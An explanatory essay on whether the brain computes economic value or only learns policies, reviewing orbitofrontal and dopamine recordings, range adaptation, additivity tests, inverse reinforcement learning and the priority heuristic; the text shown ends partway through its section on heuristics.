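# Does the brain compute economic value or only learn a policy, and can inverse reinforcement learning recover value either way?

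## What value, reward and policy mean, and what is in dispute

Neuroeconomics is the study of how nervous systems choose among goods, such as an apple and an orange. It grew out of economics, psychology and recordings from single neurons around the turn of this century. Most neuroeconomists have worked from the same model of choice, in which the brain estimates how much each fruit is worth to the person, places both values on a common scale, compares them, and directs the hand towards the fruit with the higher value.

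The same reach can be explained another way. The person has encountered apples and oranges many times. Reaching for oranges went well, and each good outcome made that reach a little more likely the next time, until seeing the two fruits was enough to trigger it. In this explanation, the brain stores a tendency to reach for the orange without storing an amount for either fruit. Someone who sees only the reach cannot tell which explanation is true, because the person takes the orange in both.

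In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv argued that brains do not, by default, represent economic value and use it to make choices. They proposed learned tendencies as an alternative. Sripada replied in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "value" refers to several different quantities in this literature.

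### Reward and economic value

A reward, R, is a number for how much a single outcome is worth to the chooser. The reward of an orange is what eating it now is worth to this person, which need not follow its price or weight. Daniel Bernoulli separated subjective from objective worth in 1738 to explain a puzzle about a coin game. The game pays 1 dollar if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 dollars if it comes on the second, 4 dollars on the third, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the average payout, and there are infinitely many endings, so the average is infinite. Yet people will not pay even 10 dollars to play. Bernoulli proposed that the worth of money grows more slowly than the amount, along a logarithmic curve. On that curve, the game is worth the same as a certain 2 dollars, ignoring any money the player already has.

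Economic value is R with further requirements. For Hayden and Niv, it is the worth of a specific item, expressed as a single cardinal number in a common currency. "Cardinal" means that an orange has its own amount of value, regardless of the other options, and not just a rank above an apple. A common currency is one scale on which unlike things, such as fruit, water, money and free time, are each valued before they are compared. Wider versions also include effort and delay. Sripada likewise requires the scale to represent magnitudes and not just order, but allows value to change nonlinearly with quantity. A fifth orange may add less value than the first, and there may be a best level of hydration, with less value on either side of it.

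### Policy, action value and prediction error

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an animal or a machine learns from reward through trial and error. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) sets out the notation. The chooser is in some state s (hungry, in front of the bowl) and takes an action a (reaching left for the apple or right for the orange). A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Someone who takes the orange nine times out of ten has π(orange | bowl) = 0.9. That frequency is consistent with the orange being far better than the apple or only slightly better.

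An action value, Q(s, a), is the sum of rewards that the chooser can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the same policy:

Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …], given sₜ = s and aₜ = a

Here E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, either because the chooser is impatient or because the situation may end before they arrive. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take there. Opening a refrigerator door has almost no reward of its own, but its Q is high if there are oranges inside.

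A simple learner of action values appears in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*. After each choice it adjusts the value of the action it took and leaves the others alone:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The learner then picks by softmax choice, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature; the lower the temperature, the more closely choice follows value. For two actions this comes to

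P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

where β is one over the temperature. In their simulations α was 0.1 and β was 2.5. Starting from a value of 0.5, one reward of size 1 lifts the chosen action to 0.55. If the two values settle at 0.9 and 0.5, the learner takes the better action about 73 per cent of the time.

The term in brackets in the update, R − Q, is a reward prediction error: the reward received minus the reward expected. When events unfold over time, the usual form compares one state with the next:

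δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Q does not appear in this formula, so a chooser can learn from prediction errors without storing any action values. In actor-critic learning, the critic estimates V and produces δ. The actor stores the policy and makes an action more probable when a positive δ follows it and less probable when a negative δ does.

### The brain regions

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, is the leading candidate for the site of economic value in the brain. In monkeys choosing between juices, researchers found OFC neurons whose firing tracked the value of an offer, the value of the chosen juice, or the identity of that juice, according to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies beside the OFC, towards the midline. Some papers use the two names for the same tissue, according to *Representations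 of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015).

The striatum lies deeper in the brain and is the main input to the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei that form a loop with the cortex. Its lower, ventral part responds to rewards and to cues that predict them. Modellers often treat its upper, dorsal part as the actor, which selects actions. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* describes this arrangement. Signals that correlate with value appear in several of these regions. Stott and Redish compared an experiment in monkeys with one in rats, and in both the ventral striatum carried value-related information earlier than the frontal region did. That order fits poorly with a simple account in which value arises in the cortex and is passed down to the striatum.

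Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release, many of them into the striatum. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how it was linked to δ. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques, depending on the experiment, fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. The same neurons did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later work found many dopamine neurons that behave differently. The match with δ is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the ventral striatum.

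Even a perfect match between dopamine activity and the prediction error δ would not show that the brain uses action values (Q) to choose, because an actor-critic model, which has no action values, also produces δ. Supporting Q would take evidence like that in two studies Jensen cites, where dopamine activity appeared to reflect the values of actions as well as of states.

### One dispute about R, another about Q

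Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean R, the worth of a single item, not the expected sum of future rewards. They deny that the brain routinely assigns the apple and the orange a worth in a common currency and chooses on that basis. Much of the debate within reinforcement learning is about whether animals store an action value, Q, for each action. R and Q differ in the refrigerator door example, but they are easy to confuse in the fruit bowl example because the choice takes only one step, so the action value of reaching for the orange is just the orange's expected reward.

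A person can reject Q and keep R. For example, a learner could receive one number after every outcome, with food and safety already on the same scale, but store only tendencies to act. It would have a common currency but no action values. Hayden and Niv concede that adding up rewards of different kinds presupposes a common scale, though they write that reinforcement-learning models need not assume that the worths on it are transitive or consistent in the way economists require. This is a large concession. Their alternative to valuation is the direct learning of policies, and a policy learner plainly does without Q, but Sripada presses them on whether it also does without R.

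One can also accept Q and reject a common-currency R. A monkey that works for one kind of juice all day could store the average number of drops that follow a press of each lever, and choose by comparing the averages. Those averages are action values, but the monkey's brain need not measure juice, safety and rest on a common scale to compute them.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein examined the evidence for the widely held view that neurons in the striatum carry action values. Earlier studies had classified 12 to 40 per cent of recorded striatal neurons as action-value neurons, depending on the significance threshold. They simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, unrelated to any task, and a standard test classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons. The test treats trials as independent, but learned values and drifting firing rates both change slowly, so they are often correlated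 by chance.

Neurons that carry the policy can also pass the test, which classifies a neuron as representing an action value if its firing correlates with exactly one of the two action values. The probability of choosing an action correlates with both, but in noisy data one of the two correlations will often miss significance, so a policy neuron is mistaken for a value neuron. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a method that avoids the drift problem to basal ganglia recordings in which others had found action-value neurons, they could not detect any. Their conclusion covers only action values in the striatum, not prediction errors, policy or the rest of the brain, so it is compatible with the OFC representing the value of a good such as an orange.

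### Three claims about value

Claims about R and Q also differ in what kind of fact they take a value to be. The most modest claim, called as-if value, is that a value function describes a person's choices. The economist Milton Friedman compared the people in economic models to a trained billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered Euclidean geometry, though he may know none. A utility function in economics describes choices in the same way. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, we can assign numbers to the options so that the person always takes the one with the higher number. Economists mostly take no position on whether the brain computes these numbers. Even the as-if claim can be false. Someone who reliably takes A over B, B over C and C over A has stable preferences that no value function fits, because A's number would have to be larger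 than itself.

A stronger claim is that value shaped the chooser through learning. Sripada describes this as a common currency in the learning phase. When a policy learner acts and rewards follow, the size of their total determines how much the probability of that action changes. The scalar value is therefore used before the choice begins, and the chooser need not consult it again.

Explicit value computation is the strongest of the claims, and the one most neuroeconomists have had in mind. On this view, the brain forms a quantity that represents value when it makes a decision, and uses that quantity to choose. A correlation between neural firing and value is not enough to establish this, because the quantity must also help cause the choice.

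Choices can fit an as-if value function even if they weren't learned from value. Suppose a child finds an orange in her lunch every day and later keeps taking oranges out of habit. A value function that ranks oranges highest fits her choices, although no reward taught her to make them. There is some biological evidence for learning by repetition. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* studied mice that had to tell sounds apart. It found that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the animal's own action, independently of reward, and reinforced repeated pairings of sound and action. It also showed that this signal alone cannot support learning guided by reward, so it can only supplement reward-based learning.

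Learning from value can occur without explicitly computing it. The sweetness of past oranges might train the child's tendency to reach for them, leaving her with only that tendency when she chooses from the bowl. Sripada counts a learner like her as evidence for the common currency, while Hayden and Niv would cite her as someone who chooses without it. They could agree about every neuron in her head and still disagree about whether she uses value, so at least this part of the dispute seems to be over what "using value" should mean.

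However, explicit computation does not guarantee as-if value. Sripada distinguishes axiomatic value, which economists construct from consistent preferences, from mechanistic value, which a brain assembles at the moment of choice and which generates the preferences. Assembly takes time and depends on attention. Suppose someone is choosing between an apple and an orange, and their attention wanders between sweetness and crunch. The orange gains value while they attend to sweetness, and the apple gains value while they attend to crunch. If a near-copy of the orange is added, the two sweet fruits split the gains from sweetness, so the orange is chosen less often while the apple keeps roughly its old share. Choices that shift in this way violate the consistency conditions of standard expected utility theory, yet a brain that computes and compares values would produce them. Erratic choice is therefore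 evidence against as-if value, but it does not rule out explicit computation.

### Inferring reward from behaviour

To infer a reward function from observed behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. If a person chooses an orange over an apple 73 per cent of the time, a softmax choice model with β = 2.5 implies that the orange's reward is 0.4 higher; with β = 1, the same behaviour implies a difference of 1. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* makes a similar assumption, modelling an animal as collecting a reward in each state minus a penalty for moving differently from how it would drift without control. IRL returns a reward function whether or not the brain computes values, so the dispute affects what that function represents. If the brain computes values,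 the function might approximate a quantity the brain uses. If rewards trained a policy, it might approximate the training signal, which may have changed or stopped since. For the child who takes oranges from repetition, it would describe her choices but correspond to nothing that ever guided them.

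## The case that the brain computes values and compares them

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, whose recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex are central to the case for explicit value computation, says in an interview for the BJKS Podcast, *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*, that there is "no doubt" that brains compute values and represent them explicitly. In his account, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham explained choices by the pleasure or pain that people expected from each option, but nobody could measure those expectations except by watching what people chose. If someone takes a cup of water over 100 dollars, an observer cannot tell whether he has chosen badly or is rich and very thirsty. By the 1930s economists had rebuilt their theory on observed choices alone. Neuroeconomists later went back to ask whether values exist.

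### What a common scale would do for a chooser

A monkey choosing between any two of ten foods could face 45 different pairs, and many more choices if the amounts varied. If it learned a separate tendency for each pair, it would need experience with all of them. If it instead assigned a value to each food, it would need only ten numbers and could choose sensibly between two foods it had never seen together. When it was no longer thirsty, it would value juice less, which would change every choice involving juice without any new learning. It could also compare unlike things, such as a drink and a rest.

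This argument shows that a common scale would be useful, but it doesn't show that brains have one. A learned policy that responded to features such as sweetness would also generalize to some new pairs of options.

In Padoa-Schioppa's good-based model, the chooser combines everything that matters about a good (its kind, amount, probability and delay, and the effort of getting it) into one subjective value. The chooser computes each good's value independently of the others, at the time of the choice, instead of retrieving a value learned earlier. The chooser then compares the goods, and only afterwards turns the result into a movement. Someone at the fruit bowl decides on the orange before deciding to reach right. A learner of action values instead assigns values to the reaches themselves, based on the outcomes of past reaches.

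Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *A framework for studying the neurobiology of value-based decision making*, gave neuroeconomics the goal of a biological account of behaviour that both the natural and social sciences could use. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, concluded from a meta-analysis that a few brain areas, mainly one part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, appear to encode values on a common scale. They presented this as a neural foundation for standard economic theory and a possible tool for measuring preferences. If they are right, the utility function, which economists had treated as a description of choices, would also describe a brain process.

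### Monkeys choosing between juices

Much of the evidence comes from a monkey experiment reported in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006). On each trial, a monkey saw two offers on a screen, such as some drops of grape juice and some drops of apple juice, and chose one with an eye movement. The amounts varied from trial to trial. The researchers recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) while the monkeys chose.

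To relate firing to value, the researchers inferred value from the monkey's choices. Suppose a monkey prefers 1 drop of grape juice to 2 drops of apple, prefers 4 drops of apple to 1 of grape, and chooses each half the time when offered 3 drops of apple or 1 of grape. At this indifference point, 1 drop of grape is worth 3 drops of apple to the monkey. If value is proportional to amount, 2 drops of grape are worth 6 of apple, and the researchers can express every offer in the same unit. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) state this assumption explicitly in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*.

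Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. Offer value cells track the value of one of the two juices, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells track the value of whatever the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells, which the early papers call taste cells, distinguish only which juice it takes. With the exchange rate above, they would encode the following quantities, in units of one drop of apple juice:

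| Offers | Likely choice | Offer value cell (grape) | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 1 apple | grape | 3 | 3 | grape |
| 1 grape, 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | apple |
| 2 grape, 3 apple | grape | 6 | 6 | grape |

A chosen value cell responds similarly to 2 drops of grape juice and 6 drops of apple juice when the monkey's choices show that it values them equally. Predicting the cell's firing requires knowing both the kind and the amount of juice. A monkey that liked apple juice more should have cells that follow a different exchange rate between the juices. This link to the monkey's preferences is the main reason to think that the neurons carry subjective value rather than a physical property of the juice.

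The researchers also tested many other variables, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that the three variables in the table explained the population's activity significantly better. Activity depended on the side of the screen or the direction of the eye movement in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, which fits the good-based model's claim that values belong to goods rather than actions.

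Signals for offers and for chosen goods seem about equally common. In slides on a later experiment, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. A response here is one neuron's activity during one period of the trial, so a neuron can count more than once. Padoa-Schioppa thinks the offer values are the input to the decision, and the chosen juice and its value are the output. If he is right, the OFC contains what a circuit would need to make the comparison itself.

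What counts as a good may be more flexible than the juice experiments suggest. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 OFC neurons in two monkeys that chose between juices when the cost of the action also varied. The responses typically did not depend on where the offers appeared, which counts against values attached to left and right. Some neurons tracked the value of a particular juice, but others tracked the value of the high-cost or low-cost option, whichever juice it contained, so a neuron's "good" can be a category that the task has created.

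### Changing the menu

If the brain computes the value of apple juice independently of the alternatives, an offer value cell for apple should respond the same way whether the other offer is grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa calls this menu invariance. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates it with a restaurant example in which the response to steak would be the same whether the other dish was salmon or lobster.

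Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested this by offering monkeys three juices in pairs. The pairs varied between trials, so a monkey might choose between A and B on one trial and between B and C on the next. The neurons' responses to a juice typically did not depend on which other juice was offered.

A monkey that compares values could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if the value of at least one option changed with the alternative. Menu-invariant values therefore make choices transitive, or free of such circles. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance in the OFC may explain why the choices of people and animals are mostly transitive. They also acknowledge that carefully designed experiments can get people to violate transitivity systematically, and they leave open where menu invariance breaks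 down. The recordings therefore support a common scale for a well-trained monkey choosing among three familiar juices, but they don't show whether the same neurons would stay invariant in situations where people's preferences go in circles.

### Other goods, and human brains

A common currency has to cover more than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which monkeys traded the amount of juice against delay or physical effort, and OFC neurons tracked the value these trade-offs implied. Watson and Platt tested goods that differ more than grape and apple juice do. Male macaques in their experiment gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity tracked the combined value of juice and picture.

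The same review describes brain-imaging studies in which people traded money against food, delay or probability, or traded the probability of electric shocks against their number. In hypothetical moral choices, people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. All of these studies found activity related to subjective value in the middle or central part of the OFC.

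Meta-analyses confirm that value signals appear in the medial OFC and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) cites several, including one by Bartra and colleagues (2013). Many studies also find that OFC activity follows expected value when a cue appears and the prediction error when the outcome arrives.

Recordings in monkeys, though, mostly show value signals further to the side. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai find this puzzling because the two regions connect to different parts of the brain and only sparsely to each other. They list several possible reasons: the regions may not correspond exactly across species, the monkeys have had long training, scanners pick up a weak or distorted signal from the central OFC, and medial activity may partly reflect bodily responses such as changes in heart rate. Pessiglione and Daunizeau point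 to newer recordings from electrodes inside human brains, which show similar value signals in both regions. This makes it more likely that the imaging method causes some of the mismatch.

Imaging also has a more basic limit as evidence for a common currency, because each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons. If one group of neurons responded to food and a separate group beside it responded to money, the scan could look the same as if every neuron responded to the value of both. There is evidence of a similar separation in rodents. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that different rodent OFC cells encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, and that many of these cells also respond to location. They suspect that differences in anatomy and in the tasks explain the contrast with monkeys. Still, the monkey result does not hold for every mammal that chooses well in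 the laboratory.

### Dopamine and marginal utility

Dopamine neurons provide a different kind of evidence. If they signal reward prediction errors, the "reward" could be the volume of juice or how much the juice is worth to the animal.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, first measured how much different amounts of juice were worth to two monkeys. They offered a gamble with equal chances of 0.1 and 1.2 ml against a certain amount, and adjusted the certain amount until the monkey was indifferent. On one day that amount was 0.76 ml. If we set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so 0.76 ml must also have a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and kept dividing the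 scale in this way. The resulting curve was shallow for small amounts, steep in the middle and shallow again for large amounts. It predicted the monkeys' valuations of 12 new gambles more accurately than each gamble's average amount of juice did.

They then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received juice without making any choice. A cue told the monkey which of three gambles it faced: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. In each gamble, the larger outcome was 0.15 ml above the average. The response to the larger outcome was about twice as strong in the middle gamble (effect size 1.4) as in the small gamble (0.7) or the large one (0.6). If dopamine neurons tracked volume, the three responses should have been equal. The utility curve is steepest in the middle, so an extra 0.15 ml adds the most utility there. The dopamine responses followed this marginal utility, which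 is the utility added by one more unit.

The evidence was weaker for below-average outcomes, where dopamine activity followed marginal utility in 14 individual neurons but not in the population as a whole. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons fire so little at rest that their firing rate has little room to drop further for worse outcomes.

The experiment is good evidence that the brain represents subjective value, because it would be odd for a curve derived from choices to reappear in neurons during a task without choices if utility were only an economist's summary. But the experiment used only one juice at a time, so it shows that the scale is curved, not that different goods share it. It also does not show that the brain compares values at the moment of choice, as the good-based model requires, because an actor-critic learner could use the same signal.

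### When the response depends on the alternative

An earlier experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999) seems to contradict menu invariance. They found OFC neurons that responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, and strongly to B when the alternative was a worse reward, C. Hayden and Niv argue that such neurons signal preference, not value. A signal that B is better than the alternative is the result of comparing them, so it cannot also be the input to that comparison.

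Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the result by range adaptation. A neuron can fire only so fast, yet the same animal may choose among small rewards at one time and large ones at another. An adapting neuron spreads its available firing rates over whatever range of values it has recently met. Padoa-Schioppa's slides express this as

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV

where c₀ is the baseline rate, Δ is the span of firing rates the neuron can use, V is the value of the offer and ΔV is the range of values in the current situation. Take a neuron with a baseline of 5 spikes per second and a span of 10. When values run from 0 to 2, an offer worth 2 produces 15 spikes per second. When they run from 0 to 10, the same offer produces 7. Reward B would be low in the range when A is around and at the top of the range when the only alternative is C, so a neuron that encodes value would behave just as Tremblay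 and Schultz observed.

Telling range adaptation apart from a preference code requires changing the alternative without changing the range. Mixing the pairs from trial to trial comes close, because full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad noted that the 1999 design could not separate the effect of the pair on offer from that of the wider condition. With mixed pairs, they found responses that were mostly unaffected by the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that the span of firing rates in offer value cells did not depend on whether the juice each cell encoded was the preferred one. This evidence favours range adaptation over a preference code in monkeys that see two offers at once.

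Hayden and Niv know of the menu experiment but say that most findings suggest that neurons' responses depend on the alternatives. They also object that no one can read an option's true value from neurons like these. In the example above, 15 spikes per second can mean a value of 2 or 10, depending on the range.

The objection is right about a single neuron, and it raises a problem for choice as well. If the range of grape offers doubles while the range of apple offers stays the same, the grape cells' response to each drop falls by half. If the brain compared the firing of grape cells with that of apple cells, a drop of grape that used to match 3 drops of apple would now match only 1.5. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers did not change the monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for adaptation.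 Similarly, when Stauffer and colleagues measured utility using only 0 to 0.5 ml of juice, the monkeys' curve reproduced the lower part of the full curve instead of compressing the whole shape into the smaller range.

The monkeys' preferences are more stable than the firing rates of their offer value cells. If those cells guide choice, some other part of the circuit must track the range of values on offer and correct for it. The circuit as a whole would then still represent a cardinal value. But the evidence for this correction is that the choices are stable, and they would also be stable if the brain did not use these cells to choose.

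Showing the offers one after the other should make valuation easier to separate from comparison. Hayden and Niv report that activity in several candidate regions follows the value of the first offer when it appears, then the difference between the two offers when the second appears. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) also reports many OFC neurons that encoded this difference when the second offer appeared. Hayden and Niv interpret the difference signal as the outcome of a comparison, and add that even the response to the first offer contains information about how likely the monkey is to choose it. But a defender of the good-based model would expect a difference signal in a region that compares values. The finding does not settle which view is right, but it shows that a pure value signal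 is hard to isolate in these experiments, even in conditions that should favour one.

### Do the neurons guide the choice?

If offer value cells are the input to choice, they should influence close decisions. When a monkey is nearly indifferent between grape and apple, a chance burst in the cells that encode the value of the grape offer should make it more likely to choose grape. Padoa-Schioppa (2013) looked for this effect in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* and was surprised not to find it. Part of the variation in near-indifferent choices came from the monkeys' tendency to repeat their previous choice.

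This counts against the model but doesn't refute it. If thousands of cells contribute to each value, random variation in one cell's firing may affect choice too little to detect. Hayden and Niv themselves list studies in which variations in firing did predict variations in choice, including a 2015 study by Conen and Padoa-Schioppa. Interventions test the causal claim more directly, and *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupts the comparison of values.

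### Things that rise and fall with value

A neuron's activity can also correlate with value because the neuron responds to something that accompanies value. A monkey that expects a good reward pays more attention, becomes more aroused and prepares to drink. In the experiment by Stauffer and colleagues, the monkeys licked for longer when a gamble was worth more, so a neuron that controlled licking would have looked like a value neuron. O'Doherty's 2014 review grouped such confounds as visceral, autonomic and skeletomotor activity. Hayden and Niv, who draw on that review, add surprise, information, the vigour of movement and the identity of the reward. Experimenters can control for some of these confounds, but not for attention that an animal directs without moving its eyes.

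These confounds are a bigger problem for some of the three groups of cells than for others. Arousal and licking should depend on what the monkey is about to get, so they could plausibly explain chosen value cells. They are a poor explanation for a cell that follows the amount of grape juice on offer even when the monkey is going to take the apple juice. Attention is harder to rule out, since a large offer of grape juice may attract attention whether or not the monkey takes it.

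Neurons that encode a reward's identity can also appear to encode its value. Suppose OFC neurons only distinguish rewards A, B and C, and each neuron has an arbitrary firing rate for each reward. The three rates can be ordered in six ways. One order rises with value and another falls with it, so a third of these neurons would appear to encode value. Hayden and Niv think an identity code could explain why some OFC neurons fire more for better rewards, some fire less and most show no relationship to value. They also cite an imaging study by Klein-Flügge and colleagues that separated the identity of outcomes from their value and found that OFC activity followed identity.

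This explanation is less likely to account for the juice experiments than for studies with three rewards. The juice experiments used many combinations of juice and amount, and an arbitrary code would rarely produce firing that rose linearly across all of them and also matched the monkey's own exchange rate between juices. The OFC certainly encodes identity, since chosen juice cells do, but it can encode value too.

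Pessiglione and Daunizeau offer a reason to expect this mixture. They built a simple artificial network with two layers, in which the first represents the features of an item and the second combines them into a value. In simulations whose total activity correlated with value about as weakly as it does in human recordings (between 0.05 and 0.1), between 49.8 and 65.6 per cent of the neurons correlated positively with value, with an average of 52.2 per cent. In recordings from monkeys, the figure was 53.8 per cent. Neurons with opposite signs are therefore compatible with a region that produces value, although the simulation does not show that the OFC is such a region.

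They also argue that people can look at a single item and rate how much they like it, which takes a position on a scale and not only a preference between two things. OFC activity follows these ratings. But Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, and a request for a rating clearly requires it. They dispute the assumption that the brain does the same in ordinary choices, when nobody asks for a rating.

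Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's critique of action-value neurons has less force here than it does for the striatum. In the juice task the experimenter sets the amounts and varies them from trial to trial, so slow drift in a neuron's firing should correlate little with them. Their point that policy neurons can be mistaken for value neurons applies more easily. If a noisy recording hides the effect of the apple offer, a neuron that represents the probability of choosing grape will look like an offer value cell for grape. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that offer value fits the population better than value difference does, which is some evidence against this mistake, because a policy neuron's firing should follow the difference.

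### The additivity test

Hayden and Niv propose a test that an identity code should fail. They start from an experiment in which Rich and Wallis taught monkeys that certain pictures stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice, with two pictures for each amount. Rich and Wallis then trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell patterns apart, to identify the amount from OFC activity. It did better than chance, but because each amount had its own pictures, the classifier might have learned to recognise four kinds of outcome without any information about how much each was worth.

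The proposed test is to show the monkey two pictures together, each of which promises 0.1 ml. The monkey must never have seen this combination before, so that it cannot have learned a separate identity for it. If OFC neurons encode value, their response should resemble the response to a familiar picture that promises 0.2 ml. If they encode identity, there is no reason for the patterns to match. Recording many neurons at once makes the test practical, because the researchers can classify the activity on a single trial, before the monkey learns about the new combination. Hayden and Niv wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had run this test.

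The test works even if a second 0.1 ml is worth less to the monkey than the first, because the two pictures together still promise the same juice as the 0.2 ml picture and should have the same value. But because the volumes are also equal, a neuron that tracked the expected volume of juice would pass too. A test for a common currency would need to combine different goods. At the exchange rate used earlier, a new combination of 1 drop of grape and 3 drops of apple should produce the same value signal as 2 drops of grape or 6 drops of apple.

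Recordings from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory come close to Hayden and Niv's design. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes monkeys that chose between bundles of two rewards. The researchers found sets of bundles that the monkeys liked equally, although the amounts in them differed. Single OFC neurons responded similarly to equally preferred bundles and more strongly to a preferred bundle, even when the less preferred one contained more of one of the rewards. Neither volume nor an arbitrary code for each bundle can explain that pattern. But the recordings did not test whether neurons respond correctly the first time a monkey meets a new sum, as Hayden and Niv's design does.

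Hayden and Niv also want evidence that the response stays the same when something other than worth changes the monkey's preference, such as repeated exposure to a picture. They cite work by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which activity in value-related areas, including the OFC, changed after such training, and they take this as evidence that the activity follows preference. A defender of value could answer that the training made the item worth more to the chooser, and we cannot tell from the recordings alone which interpretation is right.

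## The case that choice needs no common currency

Hayden and Niv doubt that more recordings of the usual kind will settle whether neurons track value or preference, because they see a problem with the concept of value itself. They observe that working out an option's value takes effort and that many choices don't require it. Researchers can measure value only through preferences, and different ways of measuring preferences give different results. Hayden and Niv conclude that no measure of behaviour can separate value from preference, so nobody can show that a neuron tracks value.

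Their published claim is only about what the brain does by default. An earlier abstract of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?*, went further and proposed "that value is not represented in the brain". One clear case of a brain choosing by value would have refuted that. The published claim is compatible with such cases, so testing it requires evidence about how people and animals choose when nothing in the task forces them to value the options.

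### Whether valuing is worth the effort

Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere, without knowing what either is worth. Hayden and Niv suspect that many real choices are like this, because the options serve different needs. When options are nearly equal, a person can choose at random, repeat her last choice or use a rule of thumb, and lose very little. Hayden and Niv also point to shoppers who spend so long comparing brands of tuna that the time is worth more than the money they save. They argue that people should find this trade-off easy if the brain valued time and money on a single scale.

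The tuna example is weak evidence against a common scale, since a shopper who had one could still misjudge how long the comparison would take. Response times are also weak evidence, because we would expect people to take longer over similar options if they compared noisy values and waited until one was clearly ahead. On that account, people choose quickly between the orange and the car because the two values are far apart at that moment.

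Sripada instead replies that a person who uses a shortcut must first choose which one to use. He draws on a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which people learn from experience how well each strategy works for each type of problem, weighing its accuracy against the time it takes. Lieder and Griffiths tested four predictions of this model against three simpler accounts of how people pick strategies, and the results favoured their model. If they are right, the shopper grabs the nearest tin of tuna but compares flats carefully because she has learned the value of each strategy for each type of problem.

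Sripada accepts that in this case value selects the shopper's strategy rather than the tuna, and that the evidence is not decisive. Hayden and Niv's claim is about the value of goods, and this shopper never assigns a value to the tuna. Their premise that people can often avoid valuing the options therefore still stands, although value may influence which strategy people use instead.

### Choosing one attribute at a time

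A heuristic is a simple rule for making a decision without using all the available information. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed one for choices between gambles. When both gambles offer only gains, the chooser proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
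2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose the choice is between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars, with nothing otherwise. The minimum gains are 3,000 and 0 dollars. They differ by more than 400 dollars, a tenth of the largest gain, so the chooser takes the certain 3,000 without looking at the probabilities.

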